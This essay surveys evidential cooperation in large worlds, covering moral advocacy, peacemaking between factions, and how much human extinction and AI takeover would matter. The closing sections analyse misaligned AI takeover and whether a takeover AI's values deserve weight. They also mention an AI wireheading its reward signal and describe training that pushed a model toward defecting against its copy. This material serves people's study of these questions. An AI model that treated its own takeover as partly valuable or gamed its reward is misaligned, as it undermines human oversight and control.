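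Moral advocacy had critics before anyone wrote about ECL. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) thought that changing a society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. Brian Tomasik had written an essay in favor of spreading values. He at first resisted Christiano's arguments but later found the case for compromise more persuasive. In a note on his website, Reducing Suffering, he now disagrees with his essay insofar as it encourages people to defect in many-player prisoner's dilemmas. He objects to purely self-promotional advocacy because it uses resources that could fund projects benefiting both sides, but he thinks people should welcome arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they really care about.

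### Why pulling harder may not help

Oesterheld uses ECL to extend this criticism to opponents on other planets. A society's values vary along many dimensions, such as how much it cares about art, knowledge or freedom, and how severely it punishes people. Along each dimension, groups pull in opposite directions, as in a tug-of-war.

Suppose a woman cares more about suffering than most ECL participants, and her society's concern for suffering is about average. She wants to increase that concern, even if people then care less about nature or happiness. But her decision to do so is evidence that people elsewhere who care *less* than average about suffering are reducing their own societies' concern for it. She can therefore expect losses elsewhere to offset her gains at home. For this reason, Oesterheld recommends against shifting a society's concern away from other participants' values and toward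 one's own.

These opponents are distant people in the same position as her, not her rivals on Earth. If she belongs to a small movement that wants more attention to suffering, they may belong to small movements that want less.

Oesterheld makes an exception for societies whose values are very different from the average participant's. He thinks it may be somewhat beneficial if all participants pull such societies toward the average. Suppose the average participant gives suffering 24% of their concern. A suffering reducer who follows this rule can campaign for more concern about suffering in a society that gives it 2%, but must campaign for less in a society that gives it 60%, even though that goes against her own values.

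As in other exchanges, she can gain from following this rule if returns diminish, so that the first efforts to reduce suffering in one society achieve more than the last efforts in the other.

The exception is easy to abuse. The evidence about what participants value is weak, and most advocates can probably convince themselves that their society neglects what they care about. If everyone who believes this promotes their own values, the contest over values continues as before. This is an example of what Gloor calls superrationalizing.

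### Two factions and a shared project

Finnveden considers a supporter of faction A who can either try to gain influence at faction B's expense or work on reducing a risk that worries both factions. He argues only that ECL favors work that both factions value. How strongly it does so depends on how much evidence her choice provides about what each faction's supporters will do.

An example with invented payoffs shows how this works. When a supporter of A spends a unit of resources on the contest, A gains 1 and B loses 1. When a supporter of B does so, B gains 1 and A loses 1. A unit spent on the shared project gives each faction *g*. The factions have equally many supporters across the universe, and each supporter's choice is *r* times as much evidence about the other faction's supporters as about her own. (This is the ratio *b*/*a* from Finnveden's model.)

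Suppose *r* is 1/3, so that for every three supporters of A who follow her, one supporter of B does too. If all four spend a unit on the contest, A gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. If all four spend it on the shared project, A gains 4*g*. She should therefore choose the shared project if *g* is more than 0.5. For any value of *r*, she should choose it if

*g*(1 + *r*) > 1 − *r*, that is, if *g* > (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

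The table also includes a kind of advocacy that benefits one faction without making the other worse off, for which the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*).

| Evidence about the other faction, relative to one's own (*r*) | Minimum *g* if the other faction loses as much as one's own gains | Minimum *g* if the other faction loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
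| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If *r* is 1, the two sides' efforts in the contest cancel out completely, so even a very poor shared project is better. But if *r* is 0.1, the low end of Finnveden's guess, the shared project has to be at least 82% as good for her faction as the contest. If DiGiovanni is right that agents may correlate much more with those who share their values, the threshold could be close to 100%, and ECL would give her hardly any reason to leave the contest. The last column supports Tomasik's distinction between kinds of advocacy, because ECL gives her less reason to abandon advocacy that takes nothing from anyone else.

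The two factions may also disagree about how much evidence their choices provide. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, derives a general condition for when two groups can both gain from a deal, assuming that at least one of them can adjust how much it contributes. In the example, a supporter who moves a unit from the contest to the shared project costs her own faction 1 − *g* and benefits the other by 1 + *g*. If *r*ᴀ is the ratio for A's supporters and *r*ʙ is the ratio for B's, a deal is possible when

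*r*ᴀ · *r*ʙ · ((1 + *g*)/(1 − *g*))² > 1.

Suppose *g* is 0.5, *r*ᴀ is 1/2 and *r*ʙ is 1/4. If everyone contributed equally, B's supporters would lose, because they need a ratio above 1/3. But the left-hand side is 9/8, so both factions can gain if A's supporters contribute more. For example, each supporter of A could move 10 units to the shared project while each supporter of B moved 7.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of supporters on each side, because members of the larger faction can each contribute less. It does assume that everyone knows how large the factions are and that all supporters of a faction are in the same situation. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could still work with considerable variation and uncertainty, though fair deals would be harder to find.

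Two groups can also cooperate at a third group's expense. In one of Finnveden's games, each of two players can pay $1 to give the other $3, but doing so takes $1 from a third player. If both pay, each gains $2 and the third player loses $2. The third player could help them too, but fully compensating her would leave them with gains of less than $2 each, so they do better to leave her out. Similarly, a project that both factions in a contest value may harm people who belong to neither.

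### Which contests the argument covers

Finnveden accepts the argument against fighting over values but doubts that it matters much in practice. Competition between AI companies and rivalry between the United States and China could both be important for the future, but he doesn't think either is well described as a contest between universe-wide value systems. His opinions about them depend mostly on who is more likely to cause a catastrophe that nearly everyone would regret, and perhaps also on who is more likely to create a society that has reasonably impartial values and can work out what those values imply.

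The argument matters more for someone determined to spread hedonistic utilitarianism or to gain power for impartial ends. Finnveden thinks ECL should make such a person somewhat more sympathetic to other universe-wide values. He gives the usual argument for cooperation and adds that if people with rival values win control of the future and come to accept ECL, they will have reason to give that person's values some weight anyway.

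ECL gives people no reason to cooperate with distant value systems if they care only about their own region or reject the kind of reasoning it requires. A moral advocate may therefore care less about *which* universe-wide values prevail, but still care a lot about whether any do.

Finnveden also doubts that advocating very specific values to influence the distant future should be a high priority. He thinks moral advocacy is more promising as a way to change near-term behavior or promote good principles of ethical deliberation. But he doesn't think the value of either depends much on whether ECL favors widely shared values.

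### Widening the moral circle

An advocate who stops trying to make her own values prevail over others' can still promote values that many participants would welcome. Oesterheld's first suggestion is to widen people's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they take into account.

Most people care far more about themselves, their families and their associates than about strangers. A participant on another planet has no such attachments to people on Earth. She might prefer Sweden to Iran because she cares about the welfare of gay people and Sweden is more tolerant of them, but she has no reason to favor either country for its own sake. She also has no special attachment to a particular human race, the human species, or minds that run on brains rather than computers. If people on Earth become less partial in these ways, their goals will be closer to hers.

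Advocacy that challenges nationalism may partly avoid the contest over whose values prevail. People who care only about their own nation have little reason to take part in ECL, so an advocate who refrains from challenging nationalism gets little evidence that distant nationalists will do anything for her.

But participants may disagree about which beings deserve moral concern and what caring about them requires. For instance, a campaign to help wild animals would still conflict with the values of any participants who are deep ecologists and oppose interfering with nature.

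Distant agents may also have narrow moral circles. Forethought warns that if only humans coordinate, they might create societies of happy humans even if other kinds of minds could get more joy or freedom from the same resources. It is more hopeful about ECL, because cooperation with aliens should favor things that appeal to many kinds of minds. But it also says that civilizations capable of ECL might mostly want things that are useful for other goals, such as survival, growth and knowledge. Such civilizations might not care whether we widen our moral circle.

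### Whether liberal values are more widely shared

Oesterheld also asks which parts of morality are common enough to be worth promoting. He uses the moral foundations theory of Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph, which divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to research by Haidt and his colleagues, liberals are concerned mainly with care and fairness, while social conservatives are concerned with all five.

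Oesterheld quotes Joshua Greene, who argues that American conservatives respect the authorities their own group recognizes rather than authority in general. They have little respect for the United Nations, for example. Nor do they want people everywhere to be loyal to their own countries, since they are glad when Iranians protest against their government. If conservatives on other planets are similar, making people here more obedient to local authorities may even be bad by those conservatives' values, because they might dislike the authorities here. Oesterheld concludes that advocates should promote care and fairness instead.

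There are several reasons to be suspicious of this conclusion. It favors the politics of the people most likely to accept ECL, and Oesterheld counts the rarity of conservatives among them as a further argument for it. But he also warns that these early adopters may be unrepresentative, and he thinks future changes in society might make people more conservative.

Oesterheld also grants some exceptions. A Christian conservative may want children to respect their parents even if the parents are Muslims or aliens, and someone who wants nature left untouched may want this on other planets too. Fairness is also not always a shared value. A progressive may think large differences in wealth are unfair, while a libertarian may think redistributing wealth is unfair. Promoting either view is another tug-of-war, although he notes that almost everyone agrees many other things are unfair.

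The comparison is also uneven. Care seems more universal than loyalty if we compare concern for everyone with loyalty to one's own group, but people can be as partial in whom they care about as in whom they obey, as parents' love for their own children shows. Some conservatives may also want people everywhere to be loyal to their own friends and communities. We don't know how many distant agents share that wish, and Greene's examples provide little evidence about it because they come from American politics.

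Oesterheld mentions research by the psychologists Napier and Luguri, who found that thinking abstractly makes people care less about loyalty, authority and purity. Their finding supports his conclusion only if the disputed construal-level theory holds for distant civilizations. His argument shows that ECL gives people little reason to promote loyalty to particular leaders, nations or religions, but it is much less convincing as a reason to make people more liberal in general.

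### Pluralism and moral reflection

The ideal compromise includes a great many concerns, but people who think hard about ethics often adopt a single theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's categorical imperative. Oesterheld sympathizes with this but thinks that, from the perspective of ECL, it would be better if everyone cared about a mixture of things.

He doubts that many agents value this kind of pluralism for its own sake. He recommends it because it can prevent conflict and make cooperation easier. Suppose two people can each produce 1 unit of art, 1 unit of knowledge, or 0.8 units of each. If one cares only about art and the other only about knowledge, together they produce 1 unit of each. If both care equally about art and knowledge, together they produce 1.6 units of each.

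Two single-minded people could get the same result by making a deal, so pluralism matters most when they can't or won't make one. Oesterheld thinks it would be good to persuade utilitarians to care about things other than welfare, but he doesn't know which things or how much weight to give them.

The benefit may also be small, because utilitarians already support many things that other people want. For example, they tend to favor a fairly even distribution of resources, since an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Oesterheld acknowledges that this overlap makes converting utilitarians less valuable, though critics of utilitarianism think the overlap is smaller than its defenders claim.

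Oesterheld also suggests encouraging people to reflect on their moral views. He thinks more agents want others to act on carefully considered values than on unconsidered ones. This is especially true of undecided agents. For instance, Oesterheld doesn't know how to deal with infinities in ethics, so he would benefit if more people thought about the problem. Many agents may not care whether distant societies reflect on their values, but few seem to oppose it.

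However, people may favor moral debate partly because they expect to win it, and they can't all be right. Someone who realized her view would lose might no longer want the debate, so people's wish for reflection may weaken as they reflect. Debate could also move people further from what distant participants want. Oesterheld cites psychological research on how attitudes can become more polarized, and says the question needs more study.

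By contrast, Gloor's second post for the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests encouraging people who are undecided about ethics to follow ECL instead of spending time on ethical deliberation. This could save them a lot of effort, but their decision to skip deliberation is evidence that undecided people elsewhere will skip it too. The compromise would then depend more on the values of people who made up their minds early, whether or not they had thought carefully.

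Oesterheld thinks ECL makes promoting pluralism and reflection more valuable than a utilitarian would otherwise consider them, but he doesn't think either is a strong candidate for a top intervention. He thinks it is much more important to ensure that AI systems use the right decision theory.

### Effective giving and preference utilitarianism

Distant agents may care about outcomes here, such as the number of crimes or selfless acts, even if they live by rules themselves. Oesterheld points out that most donations go to relatively ineffective charities. If donors thought more about consequences, they would probably achieve more by the standards of distant agents who care about outcomes. He therefore suggests spreading consequentialist ideas such as effective altruism, perhaps without promoting any particular goal.

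More effective giving helps other participants only if they approve of what the donor is trying to achieve. For example, a nationalist who becomes better at serving her nation does nothing for them. Promoting consequentialism as a complete moral theory is also risky, because some people might conclude that they may lie or break promises whenever this seems to have good results. Distant agents could then get less of the conduct they want. Advocates can avoid much of this risk by encouraging people to compare charities by their results, without asking them to judge every action that way.

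Oesterheld also considers promoting preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Applied to the whole universe, it resembles the ideal compromise, and people could accept it without accepting ECL. But the two could lead to very different priorities:

- ECL takes only participants' values into account, while a preference utilitarian may include every being that has preferences. If insects and other small minds count, they could easily outweigh everyone else because there are so many of them.
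- A compromise usually gives people weight in proportion to their power, so a billionaire's values count far more than a beggar's. Most preference utilitarians would consider this unethical.
- A preference utilitarian who rejects ECL would have no reason to spread it or to ensure that future people and AI systems reason correctly about decision theory.

He concludes that spreading preference utilitarianism is unlikely to be a top priority, though people who accept ECL should look out for ways to do it that take very few resources.

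## Preventing conflict and strengthening other people's means

Someone who accepts ECL can have a reason to make peace between people fighting over values, even if she doesn't care what either side wants and they reject ECL or have never heard of it. If both value systems are common across the universe, some distant participants in ECL probably hold each of them, and she helps those participants by helping both sides here. Oesterheld therefore suggests promoting ordinary causal cooperation, in which people affect one another directly.

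### Making peace as an outsider

Oesterheld illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between two players. He assumes that their values are equally common across the universe and that the outcome doesn't matter to anyone with other values.

| What the players do | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 3 | 0 | 3 |
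| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect. An outsider who rejects ECL and shares neither side's values has no preference among the four outcomes, so she would use no resources to change them. An outsider who accepts ECL acts as if she wanted the largest total payoff. She has a reason to lobby either player to cooperate, because a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2, which raises the total by 1.

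How much she should spend on this depends on the weight she gives to values she doesn't share. If that weight is 10%, the low end of Finnveden's guess, moving both players from defection to cooperation is worth 0.2 units to her.

The outsider should also consider how common the two value systems are. Suppose player 1's values are three times as common among participants as player 2's, and get three times the weight. If only player 1 starts cooperating, player 1's weighted loss is 3 and player 2's weighted gain is 2, so the total falls by 1 and the outsider should not ask for that. If both start cooperating, each gets 2 instead of 1, which is an improvement whatever the weights. Since nobody knows much about which values are common, it is safer to aim for a deal that benefits both sides than for a concession by one.

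Oesterheld also warns that in some conflicts, the total is lower when only one side cooperates than when neither does. Suppose a lone cooperator gets −2 instead of 0, as might happen to a militia that gives up its weapons and is then attacked. The totals are now 4 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 2 if neither does. An outsider who persuades only one side to cooperate therefore does harm. Even if the first side is certain to agree, she needs a better than one-in-three chance of persuading the second for her effort to raise the expected total. She can avoid this risk by arranging for both sides to disarm together.

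Few real conflicts are as simple as the one in the table. As Finnveden argued about the United States and China, important rivalries are often not contests between universe-wide values. If two countries fight over land that each wants for itself, distant participants probably don't care who gets it, so the outsider's total shouldn't include either country's territorial gains. Participants who care about suffering and violent death on other planets would still want the war to end. But anyone who already cares about the victims wants that too, so ECL gives them less additional reason to help end it.

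### Why the two sides might need help

A deal can often leave both sides of a conflict better off by their own values. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists competing for control of the future. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and the welfarists want to eliminate the suffering in them. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the expected value for each is 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this at about 60.

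One reason he considers for why such deals fail is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 70 from fighting and will refuse an offer of 60. An outsider whom both trust could help by giving them a more accurate estimate. This outsider could do less for people with increasing returns to resources. Someone who values a happy brain by the square of its size would rather take a 50% chance of all available matter than half of it for certain, because half the matter would produce only a quarter of the value. Tomasik thinks such people are rare.

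He expects the terms of a compromise to reflect each side's power. Under ECL, the outsider would also want them to reflect how common each side's values are elsewhere. But a side with an 80% chance of winning everything has no reason to accept a deal worth less to it than that chance, however rare its values are across the universe. The outsider can favor the weaker side only when choosing among deals the stronger side would accept.

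For practical ideas, Oesterheld refers readers to Tomasik's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013), which suggests encouraging democracy, trade, cultural exchange, dialogue between people with different moral views, and transparency between governments. It cites the physicist Leo Szilard's point that a country might want to protect foreign spies from prosecution, because they may be the only people who can convince an enemy that the country isn't planning a surprise attack. Tomasik doesn't expect to find easy opportunities in promoting dialogue and reducing violence, because so many people already work on them, but he considers them relatively safe bets.

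### Whom peace might harm

Peacemaking is less clearly good if it hurts other participants. Tomasik notes that greater surveillance and government power probably reduce the risk of catastrophe and so make space colonization more likely, which people focused on preventing suffering may not welcome.

In a stranger example from Oesterheld, ECL would recommend sabotaging cooperation between nuclear powers. This cooperation seems good for all of them, since nearly everyone would prefer to avoid a nuclear war. The example supposes that humanity would survive a war and recover quickly, but that the survivors might have seen and committed so much violence that they and their descendants cared less about violence toward animals, criminals, the weak and the poor. It also supposes that enough agents elsewhere want societies to follow values like these.

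Oesterheld doesn't find this plausible. The argument needs more assumptions than the case for peace, and less likely ones: humanity must recover, its values must change in this particular way and stay changed, and enough participants must want the result. Hardship can also make people more compassionate. He would expect a catastrophe to make people more tribal, and tribal values tend to count for less in the compromise. Agents who want the survivors' values to prevail would also have to outweigh all those who object to the war itself.

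### When one side accepts ECL

Suppose player 1 accepts ECL and player 2 doesn't. Player 1 now tries to maximize the total payoff, while player 2 still cares only about his own. If player 2 cooperates, she gets a total of 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is now her dominant move, meaning it is better for her whatever he does. In a single round she should cooperate even if she is sure he will defect, although she then gets nothing from the game by her original values and her gains come from agents elsewhere.

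This assumes that she gives his values as much weight as her own. If she gives them a weight of *w*, she loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2*w*, so she should cooperate only if *w* is more than one half. The weight of 0.45 in Finnveden's example is slightly too low.

Most conflicts on Earth last for many rounds, which changes what player 1 should do. If she always cooperates, player 2 gets 3 per round by defecting and only 2 by cooperating, so he will keep defecting. She then gets a total of 3 per round instead of the 4 she could have had. Oesterheld suggests that she might therefore punish defection to some extent, as successful strategies do in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma.

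Whenever she answers defection with defection, the total for that round falls from 3 to 2. If one round of this persuades player 2 to cooperate from then on, she makes up the loss in the next round and gains 1 in every round after that. But if he won't change, she loses 1 in every round she punishes him, and would do better to cooperate.

Player 2 may realize this and wait for her to give up. Two selfish players can deter each other by threatening to go back to defecting, as they would in a single round. Each would then get 1 per round instead of 2, which is enough to deter a player who values the next round more than half as much as the present one. This threat fails after player 1 accepts ECL, because in a single round she would cooperate and player 2 would defect, which is the outcome he likes best. He has a reason to cooperate only if he believes she will punish him even though it lowers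 the total payoff for that round.

Economists have found similar problems among people who care about each other. In Nakao's *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (2008), two players repeatedly decide how much to give each other. Altruism makes them less tempted to cheat but also less afraid of cooperation breaking down, since altruists would keep giving something anyway. If the cost of giving rises with the square of the amount, more altruism always makes cooperation easier to sustain. If the cost rises with the fourth power, cooperation is hardest to sustain for moderately altruistic players.

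Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, imagines islanders who can carry their empty beer bottles to a bin or throw them into a neighbor's garden. The threat of everyone else throwing bottles into their garden can keep people from littering. Povey finds that this threat generally fails if the islanders are too altruistic, partly because they become less willing to punish one another.

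In both models, everyone is equally altruistic. Player 1's situation is worse in one respect, because she has become less willing to punish while player 2 is as tempted to defect as ever. She resembles the helper in the Samaritan's dilemma, which the economist James Buchanan described. The helper would rather help than not, but also wants the recipient to make an effort. According to an article in ProMarket, the helper has to withhold help until the recipient makes that effort, and accept a short-term loss by doing so.

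Player 1 may be able to limit the harm her punishments do by choosing them carefully. If player 2 wants money for himself and more art in the universe, she can refuse to do business with him without obstructing his work for art, which distant participants may also value. Oesterheld notes that researchers have rarely studied this type of game. He says that the right way to play it repeatedly needs more work and doesn't propose a particular strategy.

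### Giving people more means

An outsider can also help people by increasing their capabilities, which include health, education, knowledge, property and political rights. Oesterheld distinguishes two ordinary reasons for doing this. The outsider may value people's ability to pursue their goals for its own sake, or she may share some of their goals. Someone mainly concerned with animal suffering may have neither reason, since people with more power could harm animals as well as help them. ECL gives her a reason to strengthen people whose goals she doesn't share, as long as participants elsewhere share a significant part of those goals.

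Suppose a community has 100 units of resources and spends 20% of them on goals that many participants share. If someone teaches it a better farming method and its resources grow to 150 units, its spending on those goals rises from 20 units to 30. Measures that only transfer power may not increase this spending. If citizens take control of the 100 units from a dictator and also spend 20% on shared goals, participants elsewhere are no better off. They gain only if the citizens spend more on those goals than the dictator did. ECL therefore doesn't automatically add a reason to support democracy, though someone who values it for other reasons can still support it.

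Oesterheld compares this with the work of Evan Williams, who asked in a 2011 dissertation what policies to adopt if we don't know which moral theory is correct. Williams wanted to strengthen people who might have some access to the moral truth, and defended democracy and liberty partly on these grounds. ECL is more selective because it favors people whose values are typical of participants. For example, Oesterheld thinks it is much more important under ECL to support consequentialists.

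Oesterheld doubts that raising other people's capabilities will often be a top intervention, partly because they would use much of the help for things other than shared goals. If they spend 20% of any extra resources on shared goals, a unit of help must increase their resources by more than five units to do better than spending the unit on those goals directly. He would still take good opportunities that require few resources, such as sharing knowledge, since the person who shares it also keeps it.

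In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), Nguyen and Aldred call the interventions chapter of Oesterheld's paper "a little outdated", but they are fairly confident that agents who think about ECL tend to want more resources. This is a weak argument for making people on Earth richer, since those agents may want resources only for their own projects.

### What ECL adds to ordinary reasons for cooperating

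*Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Tomasik, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) recommends helping other value systems when this takes little sacrifice, and stopping if they defect. Its example is a fair attended by supporters of two rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, who each consider the other editor harmful. Each group can either help organize the fair, which attracts sign-ups for both editors, or work only on its own booth. If both groups help, each gets 10 by its own values. If neither helps, each gets 7.5. If only one helps, it gets −2.5 and the other gets 20.

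A group that helps therefore gives up 10 and gives the other 12.5. At a single fair, ECL would justify helping only if the group gave its rival's values more than 80% as much weight as its own. But if the fair takes place every year, and the rival would never help again after the group failed to help once, a group that values next year's results more than 80% as much as this year's has a selfish reason to help.

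Tomasik also gives reputation, gratitude and the way each act of cooperation strengthens a general norm as reasons to cooperate. People who are uncertain about ethics have a further reason, because they may come to share the values they helped. None of these reasons depends on distant agents or an unusual decision theory.

However, most of these reasons depend on other people noticing. Tomasik advises against defecting in secret, mainly because people might find out. ECL's reason against defecting is just as strong when nobody can find out. His advice also applies more strongly to powerful groups, while ECL can give us reason to help a group too weak ever to return the favor, if its values are common elsewhere.

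The two approaches also differ on what to do about a group that keeps defecting. Tomasik would stop helping it. But as Gloor noted in his second post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, the people someone deals with on Earth need not be her partners in ECL. Their defection is therefore little evidence that distant agents with the same values are defecting. She may have to withhold help to protect herself or change the group's behavior, but she still has a reason to care about its values.

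## Human extinction, AI takeover and the value of human control

People who work to prevent human extinction for the sake of the distant future often have in mind the many galaxies that humanity's descendants could settle. If humans die out, alien civilizations might settle some of those galaxies instead. If ECL gives us reason to care about what those civilizations value, human extinction is still a great loss, but a smaller one than if nobody did anything good with that space.

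### Extinction without AI

Suppose a pandemic kills everyone on Earth before anyone has built a powerful AI. Based on an older estimate of his, Finnveden concludes that aliens would eventually settle about two thirds of the space we would have reached before them. The other third would stay empty because only we could ever have reached it.

Even the last third might not stay empty, because another intelligent species could evolve on Earth. Finnveden thinks this is fairly likely, since intelligence here has recently increased quickly compared with the time the planet has left. If there is a one-third chance that no such species evolves, the expected share of our space that nobody uses is ⅓ × ⅓, or 1/9.

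Let *w* be the weight we give to space used for another civilization's values, compared with space used for our own. If we survive, we get all the space, which we can count as 1. If we die out, others use 8/9 of it, which is worth 8/9 × *w* to us. Our survival is therefore worth

1 − *w*(1 − 1/9).

This is about 0.56 with a weight of 0.5, but only 0.11 with a weight of 1, because survival then matters only for the space that would otherwise stay empty. Rounding slightly, Finnveden concludes that going from no concern for aliens' values to equal concern would reduce the value of preventing this kind of extinction by at most a factor of ten. He expects the actual reduction to be less than half, since he doubts that random aliens' values deserve more than half the weight of ours.

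ECL causes only part of the reduction in the value of survival. In Finnveden's example, we give a random civilization's values a weight of 0.18 without ECL and 0.45 with it. This lowers the value of survival from 0.84 to 0.60, or by 29%. Someone who thought preventing pandemics was twice as valuable as her next best project would still prefer it.

The formula also assumes that a new species on Earth would appear in time to reach everything that only we could have reached. It applies only to values for which twice as much space is about twice as good, so a person who mainly wants to save the people alive today, or to preserve human languages and art, still has just as much reason to prevent extinction.

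As usual in ECL, we benefit through other civilizations that make the same decision, not through the aliens who settle our space. If we worry slightly less about extinction and slightly more about making space colonization go well, this is evidence that distant aliens do the same. Some of them may die out as a result, and neighbors who share our values may then settle the space they leave.

The decision can be good even when the aliens who die out share our values. In an example from Finnveden, a civilization shifts its resources so that its risk of AI takeover falls by 0.1 percentage points and its risk of extinction from other causes rises by 0.1001 percentage points. This makes it 0.0001 percentage points more likely to lose its future, but in 0.1% of cases it leaves behind empty space that others can settle, instead of space controlled by a misaligned AI. The shift is worthwhile if empty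 space is better than AI-controlled space by more than about a thousandth of the value of a successful future.

### How crowded space is

Later work on how densely civilizations fill space gives a similar result. According to *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, if humanity never settled space, other civilizations would take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used. Finnveden's numbers imply 89%, including what a new species on Earth would use.

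The 84% estimate depends partly on decision theory. If we choose for our exact copies as well as ourselves, our choice has most of its effects where most of the copies are. A universe crowded with civilizations contains many more copies of us than a nearly empty one, so we should choose as if ours were crowded. Someone who rejects this reasoning could think that much more of our space would stay empty.

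The table shows what survival is worth for different weights and different shares of empty space. The first column of results assumes Finnveden's estimate for aliens but no new intelligent species on Earth.

| Weight on others' values | 33% stays empty | 16% stays empty | 11% stays empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

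The value of survival depends more on the weight given to others' values than on the share of empty space, at least within this range. If that weight is 0.45 or less, better estimates of how common aliens are would change the value of survival by only about ten percentage points.

Another argument for a weight close to 1 doesn't require ECL. Other civilizations might create about as much value as ours with the same resources. The 84% estimate comes from a series of posts that explores this possibility. The argument starts from the principle of mediocrity, which says we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence otherwise.

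This is a weak basis for such a large change in priorities. Someone with specific values has some reason to expect humans to share them more often than aliens do. And even if human and alien futures are equally good on average, people on Earth have many more ways to improve the human future.

### When an AI's success would count for something

A misaligned AI that took control of Earth would probably keep out aliens who would otherwise have settled part of the space within our reach, and it could fill that space with whatever it valued. But if ECL gives us reason to care about the AI's values, its success would also be worth something.

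Giving some weight to a misaligned AI's values would be evidence that distant AIs with similar values give some weight to ours. An alien AI that faithfully serves its makers does not count as misaligned, however strange its goals seem to us, and helping it is the same as helping its makers.

For this to work, the AI must have universe-wide values that AIs elsewhere share. Some AIs may not have such values. Oesterheld's *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs* gives the example of wireheading, in which an AI manipulates its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Such an AI might care little about what happens anywhere else. The AIs elsewhere that share the values of the AI on Earth must also be open to ECL, since otherwise they have no reason to help us. Finally, our choices must be evidence about theirs.

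Finnveden thinks these considerations are unlikely to more than halve the value of AI alignment work. Even if our choices are evidence about AIs' choices, he would be surprised if a random AI's values deserved more than half the weight of our own. By default, AIs might also lack universe-wide values or reject ECL. He adds that ECL may also reduce the value of preventing other kinds of extinction, which is the main alternative for many longtermists. The two reductions therefore partly cancel out when comparing alignment with that alternative.

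An example with invented probabilities shows how much the conditions matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI has universe-wide values and, if it does, a 50% chance that AIs with such values are open to ECL. Suppose also that we give its values a weight of 0.5 if both are true and no weight otherwise. The AI's success is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so preventing the takeover keeps 87.5% of its original value. Extinction from another cause, such as a pandemic, would leave most of our space to evolved alien civilizations, whose values deserve more weight than the AI's. If that weight is 0.45, preventing such an extinction keeps only 60% of its original value. On these numbers, ECL is a reason to shift effort from other extinction risks *toward* AI takeover.

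An AI takeover could also have negative value. Sotala and Gloor warned that an AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of workers that feel pain, if pain were the most efficient way to control them. Suffering reducers everywhere would object to this, though distant AIs that share its goals might not. Someone who gives weight to the values of both groups has to subtract the harm of the suffering from the value of the AI's success.

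### Whether our choices are evidence about AIs

The case for cooperating with AIs depends most on the last condition. Finnveden thinks our decisions are less likely to be evidence about what distant misaligned AIs do than about what distant aliens do. AIs' minds and the situations in which they make decisions probably differ more from ours. For instance, humans are deciding how carefully to build an AI, while a misaligned AI may be deciding what to do with a galaxy. In a companion post, Finnveden says that after more thought he might conclude that cooperating with AIs is just as reasonable as cooperating with evolved civilizations.

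Oesterheld agrees that the connection may be much weaker, partly because people design AIs while natural selection produced us. But he also sees a reason to expect AIs to take this kind of reasoning seriously. Others can read and copy an AI's code, so an AI may often deal with copies of itself or with agents that can predict what it will do.

As Nguyen and Aldred pointed out, a superintelligence that already knows what we do may have nothing left to influence. Much like them, Oesterheld replies that AIs should commit to cooperating before they learn this much. He expects them to learn about ECL before they know enough evolutionary psychology to work out what fraction of humans in the universe cooperate. An AI at that stage still has a reason to commit, because its commitment is evidence that others make similar ones. Overall, he thinks we should try to cooperate with AIs.

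His reply depends on what AIs learn first and on whether they can commit themselves in time. Today's language models learn about human behavior and decision theory from the same text, so they may have no clear moment when they understand ECL but not people. Still, they are very far from knowing how many distant humans cooperate.

Learning from human writing could also make AIs reason more like us than a mind designed from scratch would. But further training can change how they make decisions. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot plays against a copy of itself. Each player can in effect give up 1 point to give the other 2, so each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. The model should cooperate if its evidential influence on the copy is above 0.5,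 which is a low threshold for copies. After reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behavior) on such games, the model favored causal decision theory more than before.

This could happen whenever training rewards each copy separately. A copy gets 1 point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other copy does, so training strengthens the habit of defecting. An AI that kept this habit would have little interest in ECL. But a much more capable AI might reconsider how it makes decisions, so one experiment on a current model is limited evidence about AIs that could take over a civilization.

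DiGiovanni suggests that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, which raises a more general problem. A misaligned AI differs from us in its values, origins and abilities. If each difference weakens our influence, distant AIs may be among the agents we influence least. They would then deserve a weight much lower than 0.5, even if nearly all of them accepted ECL.

### Why it still matters which values an AI starts with

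In his 2017 paper, Oesterheld argued that giving AIs good values matters even if they accept ECL, because the compromise utility function they would adopt depends on the values each AI starts with. He rejected the argument that good values are unnecessary because all such AIs would adopt the same compromise, whether they originally wanted to make paperclips or to reduce suffering.

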